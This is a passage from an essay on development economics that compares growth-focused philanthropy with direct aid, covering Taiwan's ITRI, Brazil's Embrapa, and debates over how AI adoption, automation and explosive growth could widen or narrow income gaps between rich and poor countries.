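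A rough calculation shows the appeal of such grants. If the average person in Tamil Nadu has an income of $2,500, a dollar to them is worth 20X under logarithmic utility. To match GiveWell's top charities, at roughly 1,000X, the original $500,000 would have to produce $25 million in extra income, or about 33 cents per resident. That seems a low bar, but only gains that the grant caused would count, and Tamil Nadu might have made the same reforms without it. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues accept that they "may never know" whether their grants raised growth.

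They also say that paying for policy advice won't work in general, because politics holds back reform more often than ignorance does. Instead, they look for moments when a government is ready to act and an adviser is a good fit for it. This approach is closer to Pritchett's think-tank example than to Tadepalli's programmes for firms, but their trade ideas are closer to Tadepalli's. They cite Nunn on anti-dumping duties and suggest advocating the renewal of an American law that lets many African goods in duty-free.

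Coefficient Giving's *Global Growth* now gives the programme's budget as at least $40 million over the first three years, in partnership with the Livelihood Impact Fund. That is less than half the cost of an average World Bank project. The programme funds policy research and advice in LMICs and advocacy in rich countries, and is exploring export manufacturing, energy and debt relief. Its director, Justin Sandefur, had earlier proposed with Subramanian that the US subsidise African textile exports, and Tadepalli credits them for the "long-distance" name.

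### Research institutes in Taiwan and Brazil

Tadepalli's more recent work is about governments that built up their own technology. In Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance* (2026), he describes the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which Taiwan's government founded in 1973, when the country mostly exported textiles and cheap electronics. He traces ITRI's chip programme to a 1974 meeting of seven men in a Taipei breakfast shop.

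Tadepalli discussed ITRI and a Brazilian counterpart, Embrapa, in Ideas in Development's *How two research institutes, founded in 1973, changed Taiwan and Brazil*. ITRI licensed chip technology from an American company, RCA, and sent engineers to learn in its factories. Some of them later led UMC and TSMC, the chipmakers that ITRI spun off. He thinks the training mattered more than the blueprints. This fits the earlier research on firms, in which Chinese factories that received only Soviet machines lost their advantage within 20 years, while those that also received Soviet training kept theirs for decades longer.

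In its first decade, Embrapa spent about 20% of its budget sending staff abroad for PhDs. Its scientists then found ways to treat the acidic soil of the Cerrado, a vast tropical region, and bred soybeans that could stand the heat. *Public R&D Meets Economic Development* (Akerman, Moscona and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Embrapa raised Brazil's agricultural productivity by 110%, with benefits 17 times its cost.

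This is the kind of estimate Tadepalli couldn't find in 2023, but it doesn't put Embrapa ahead of the best direct aid. If the average beneficiary had an income of $5,000, a dollar to them would be worth 10X and Embrapa's return would be about 170X. Embrapa would match GiveWell's top charities only if the average beneficiary lived on about $850 a year.

Embrapa is also an unusually successful institute. Asked about survivorship bias, Tadepalli said that success stories in technology policy are so rare that even biased lessons are worth having. A reader of the interview objected that the successes all had committed governments behind them, which a donor can't supply. Brazil's military government wanted to develop the Cerrado and protected Embrapa for years before it had results. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, has worked in sub-Saharan Africa for five decades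 without producing a change on that scale, and the reader thinks it lacked such a government. If so, copying Embrapa would depend on the political institutions that Tadepalli left out of his series.

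## What AI may do for growth in poor countries

Embrapa needed decades to adapt foreign science to Brazilian soil. AI might spread much faster, because anyone with a phone and a connection can use it. The subject came up in December 2023 in the comments on *What do we really know about growth in LMICs?*, where Tadepalli had written that most people who leave farming now go into services, not factories. This has been a poor way for countries to get rich, because services are hard to sell abroad and employ mainly educated people. He thought it would be "exceptionally valuable" to find technology that made services easier to export, or easier for less skilled workers to provide.

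A reader suggested that AI could either help or hurt growth in poor countries. Instant translation would let people without fluent English serve foreign customers, but AI agents that write code could replace contract programmers.

Tadepalli appears to have written the reply, which was sceptical of both ideas. Most technologies reach poor countries late, and the author expected AI to be no exception, because firms have less reason to replace low-paid workers. For example, US companies became less likely to automate once they could invest in China. The author also expected AI to spread slowly within each country, and thought a city that adopted it couldn't export the benefits because services are "nontradable". The author guessed that AI would have no "first order impact" on service sectors in developing countries.

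This doesn't answer the reader's worry about programmers. A programmer in Bangalore can lose work because a customer in Chicago starts using AI, whatever Indian firms do. The Chinese example supports the worry. If companies use fewer machines when they can hire cheap workers abroad, they may hire fewer workers abroad when machines get cheaper. The reply also assumes services can't be exported, although the post above it cites India's IT sector as exporting services at scale. The guess is more convincing for shops, repairs and haircuts.

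### How far AI has spread

The prediction of slow adoption has held up fairly well in the poorest countries. An IMF paper measured AI-related activity on Windows devices and found that poor countries lag in using language models. According to Anthropic's figures for its model Claude, Singapore's share of use is about 4.6 times its share of population, while India's is 0.27 times and Nigeria's is 0.2 times.

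Middle-income countries fit the prediction less well. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, a reanalysis of Anthropic's estimates, finds that these countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia, use AI more than their incomes predict. It attributes this to factors such as education, English and internet infrastructure. In low-income countries, use still closely follows income.

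These figures measure where people use AI, but not whether it makes them more productive. They also omit the contracts a country loses when its foreign customers start using AI, so the question about service exports remains open. That question has become more urgent because, according to METR, which tests AI models, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

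### Ideas, machines and firms

In September 2024 Tadepalli posted a reading list on growth theory in which he explained what several models imply about AI. In the standard model, growth comes from ideas, which any number of people can use at once. Aghion, Jones and Jones added AI to this model in 2019. Tadepalli wrote that in their version, automating production has only a modest effect, but automating research could raise growth dramatically.

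But Tadepalli pointed out that nobody flies on "the idea of an airplane". In a 2024 model by Jones and Liu, technology raises output only when someone builds it into machines. Under this model, AI could invent a thousand products and growth would still be slow if factories couldn't make them efficiently. Tadepalli noted that advanced robots might in that case do more for growth than a larger supply of ideas. In Klette and Kortum's model, innovation reaches the economy through firms' new products, so AI would achieve little if workers and managers resisted it.

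A small example shows how much a bottleneck can matter. Suppose output depends equally on research and manufacturing, combined by a harmonic mean:

output = 2 / (1/research + 1/manufacturing)

With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If AI raises research a hundredfold, output rises only to about 1.98, and more research can never push it past 2. But manufacturing becomes much more valuable, because doubling it would now raise output by 98%, compared with 33% before AI.

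The result depends on how badly one input substitutes for the other. With a geometric mean, the same hundredfold increase would raise output tenfold.

Tadepalli called the idea-based model "overrated by EAs" and doubted that it suited either AI or global development. This criticism of the model was not a forecast that AI would do little. He also warned that writing a growth model "never proves anything to be true", and thought the models he had covered for AI assumed away many of poor countries' problems.

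### The dispute over explosive growth

Some economists think AI could cause explosive growth, in which the world economy grows roughly 30% a year, about ten times faster than in recent history. Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes growth grants, summarises the dispute in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Most mainstream economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while people inside AI companies expect growth of 10–20% or more after full automation.

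Those who expect a large acceleration argue that AI can remove the bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek calculate that fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, would make growth accelerate without limit within six years. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone could greatly raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. That conclusion is stronger than the one Tadepalli drew from the 2019 model.

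However, a central result of that same 2019 model is that growth ends up depending on the tasks machines can't yet do. Some jobs may stay with people because of regulation or because customers prefer a human. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected growth of only about 5% a year in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. In the harmonic-mean example, the limit of 2 disappears once machines can do the manufacturing as well as the research, so much of the dispute depends on how soon robots can do most physical work.

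Tadepalli has become much more impressed by AI itself. In April 2026, Matthews admitted in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026) to having wrongly dismissed concerns about AI in 2015. Tadepalli commented on the post that he had thought AI was "a nothingburger" and had found a report forecasting human-level AI by 2047 "ludicrously optimistic". He now thinks he was wrong, and that the AI safety community was right about AI progress or even underestimated it. He left open whether that community had done much to reduce the risks.

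It is unclear whether he still holds his 2023 guess, which relied more on low wages and slow adoption than on any limit to what AI can do. At GovAI he now studies how AI will affect growth in developing countries, and he wants to design economic evaluations for AI models. The Roots of Progress Institute lists among his recent essays one on how to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His current views on explosive growth and on whether AI will help poor countries catch up remain unclear.

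### What a ten-year delay would cost

Latham-Proença has built a model of the point about low wages. In it, each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. As AI makes machines cheaper, they take over more tasks and growth speeds up.

A robot that cost $50,000 a year to run would save money if it replaced a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would become worth using in Lilongwe after about 14 years. Poor countries also face higher interest rates and less reliable electricity, and more of their output comes from farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than office work.

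The model therefore puts poor countries on the same path as rich ones, but later. Latham-Proença assumes a ten-year delay, based partly on a study by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that computers and mobile phones reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones. Newer technologies have arrived sooner than older ones did, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how heavily they use them has widened.

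A fixed delay creates a much larger income gap when growth is fast. A country ten years behind on a path of 2% annual growth has 18% less income than the leader. At 18% growth, the model's rate for a fully automated economy, it has 81% less. In the central scenario, average income in LMICs outside China after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. These countries would still be far richer than today, but the gap would resemble the one that opened after the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's income per head rose from five times Mali's to 25 times. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a second such divergence.

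The model assumes that robots can do most physical work. If they can't, Latham-Proença concedes, the argument becomes "much less important", because poor countries could specialise in exporting physical goods. The model also combines people and machines with a form of geometric mean, so bottlenecks matter less than they do in the harmonic-mean example.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought the model was too optimistic in another way. Many countries never finished adopting electricity or computers, so a delay modelled as ten years might last longer. Latham-Proença agreed that this was likely.

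Capable robots could also stop poor countries from growing as earlier ones did, by exporting goods made with low-wage labour. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* attributes much of South Korea's rise to workers who made exports for a fraction of what labour cost in rich countries. Machines that cost less than those workers would remove this advantage. Another essay, *AI could keep poor countries poor*, calls this "kicking over the development ladder". More demand from richer countries would help, but Latham-Proença expects it to go mostly to minerals, energy and tourism, and doubts that it would make Ethiopia's garment industry more viable.

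### Can AI replace missing experts?

The best argument that AI could help poor countries catch up faster is that it supplies expertise they lack. If a Nigerian firm struggles to run a chemical plant because it can't find enough chemical engineers, an AI model might do part of their job. Latham-Proença considers this a reason for hope, though not enough to outweigh the barriers to automation. Stanford GSB's *Note on the Four Lenses of AI Adoption in Developing Economies* describes entrepreneurs who already use AI to get around poor infrastructure, including a Brazilian education company and African developers of language models. These cases show that firms can build useful products, but not that AI has raised a country's growth.

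The harmonic mean also implies that AI would raise output a great deal, as the optimists expect, only if expertise is the scarce input. If expertise is at 0.1 and everything else is at 1, for example, output is about 0.18. A hundredfold increase in expertise would then raise output tenfold, to about 1.8.

Often something else is scarce too. AI-assisted ultrasound can help a midwife spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs a surgeon, blood and a hospital she can reach in time. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* studies geography, institutions and trade as constraints. AI advice can remove few of these directly.

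Much expertise is also hard to pass on in words. Few of the Indian textile firms had adopted better management practices before the free consultants came, although anyone could read about them. AI would have to teach practical skill, not just provide information, to replace the consultants' training or the training Taiwan's engineers got at RCA.

AI may also need local adaptation, as Embrapa's crops did. A tuberculosis detection model that had passed tests elsewhere caught only about a quarter of abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* summarizes its approach for developing countries as "Adopt and adapt, then advance".

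### Growth work or direct aid

The arguments affect the choice between growth work and direct aid, though Tadepalli drew no conclusions for donors in the 2023 exchange or the reading list.

If AI quickly made poor people richer without help from donors, direct aid would be most valuable now. Under logarithmic utility, once someone's income has risen from $500 to $5,000, an extra dollar does them a tenth as much good. Malaria nets would look even better, since a child who survives would grow up in a much richer country. Growth programmes that take decades to work would mostly come too late, though speeding up the boom would still be valuable.

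If AI spread slowly everywhere, as the 2023 reply predicted for poor countries, the choice would stay roughly where it was in 2020.

The case for growth work is strongest if rich countries accelerate and poor ones lag. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $381 trillion in the units of Davidson's model. To match GiveWell's top charities, at roughly 1,000X, its $40 million growth programme would have to produce $40 billion of value. Speeding up adoption across low- and middle-income countries outside China by about an hour would be enough. If the scenario had only a 10% chance of happening, the programme would have to speed up adoption by about nine hours.

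This is the 2020 argument with a larger potential benefit. Nobody could measure an effect of one hour or show which grant had caused it, even though an hour sounds easy to achieve. Latham-Proença expects economic policy to make a difference but admits not knowing exactly which policies would.

A lag would also strengthen the case for direct aid, since donors in rich countries would have far more to give while many recipients stayed poor. Unequal gains within poor countries would have a similar effect. When India's service sector grew, the benefits went mainly to well-off people in cities. If AI followed that pattern, national income could rise quickly while a dollar given to a poor farmer did almost as much good as before.
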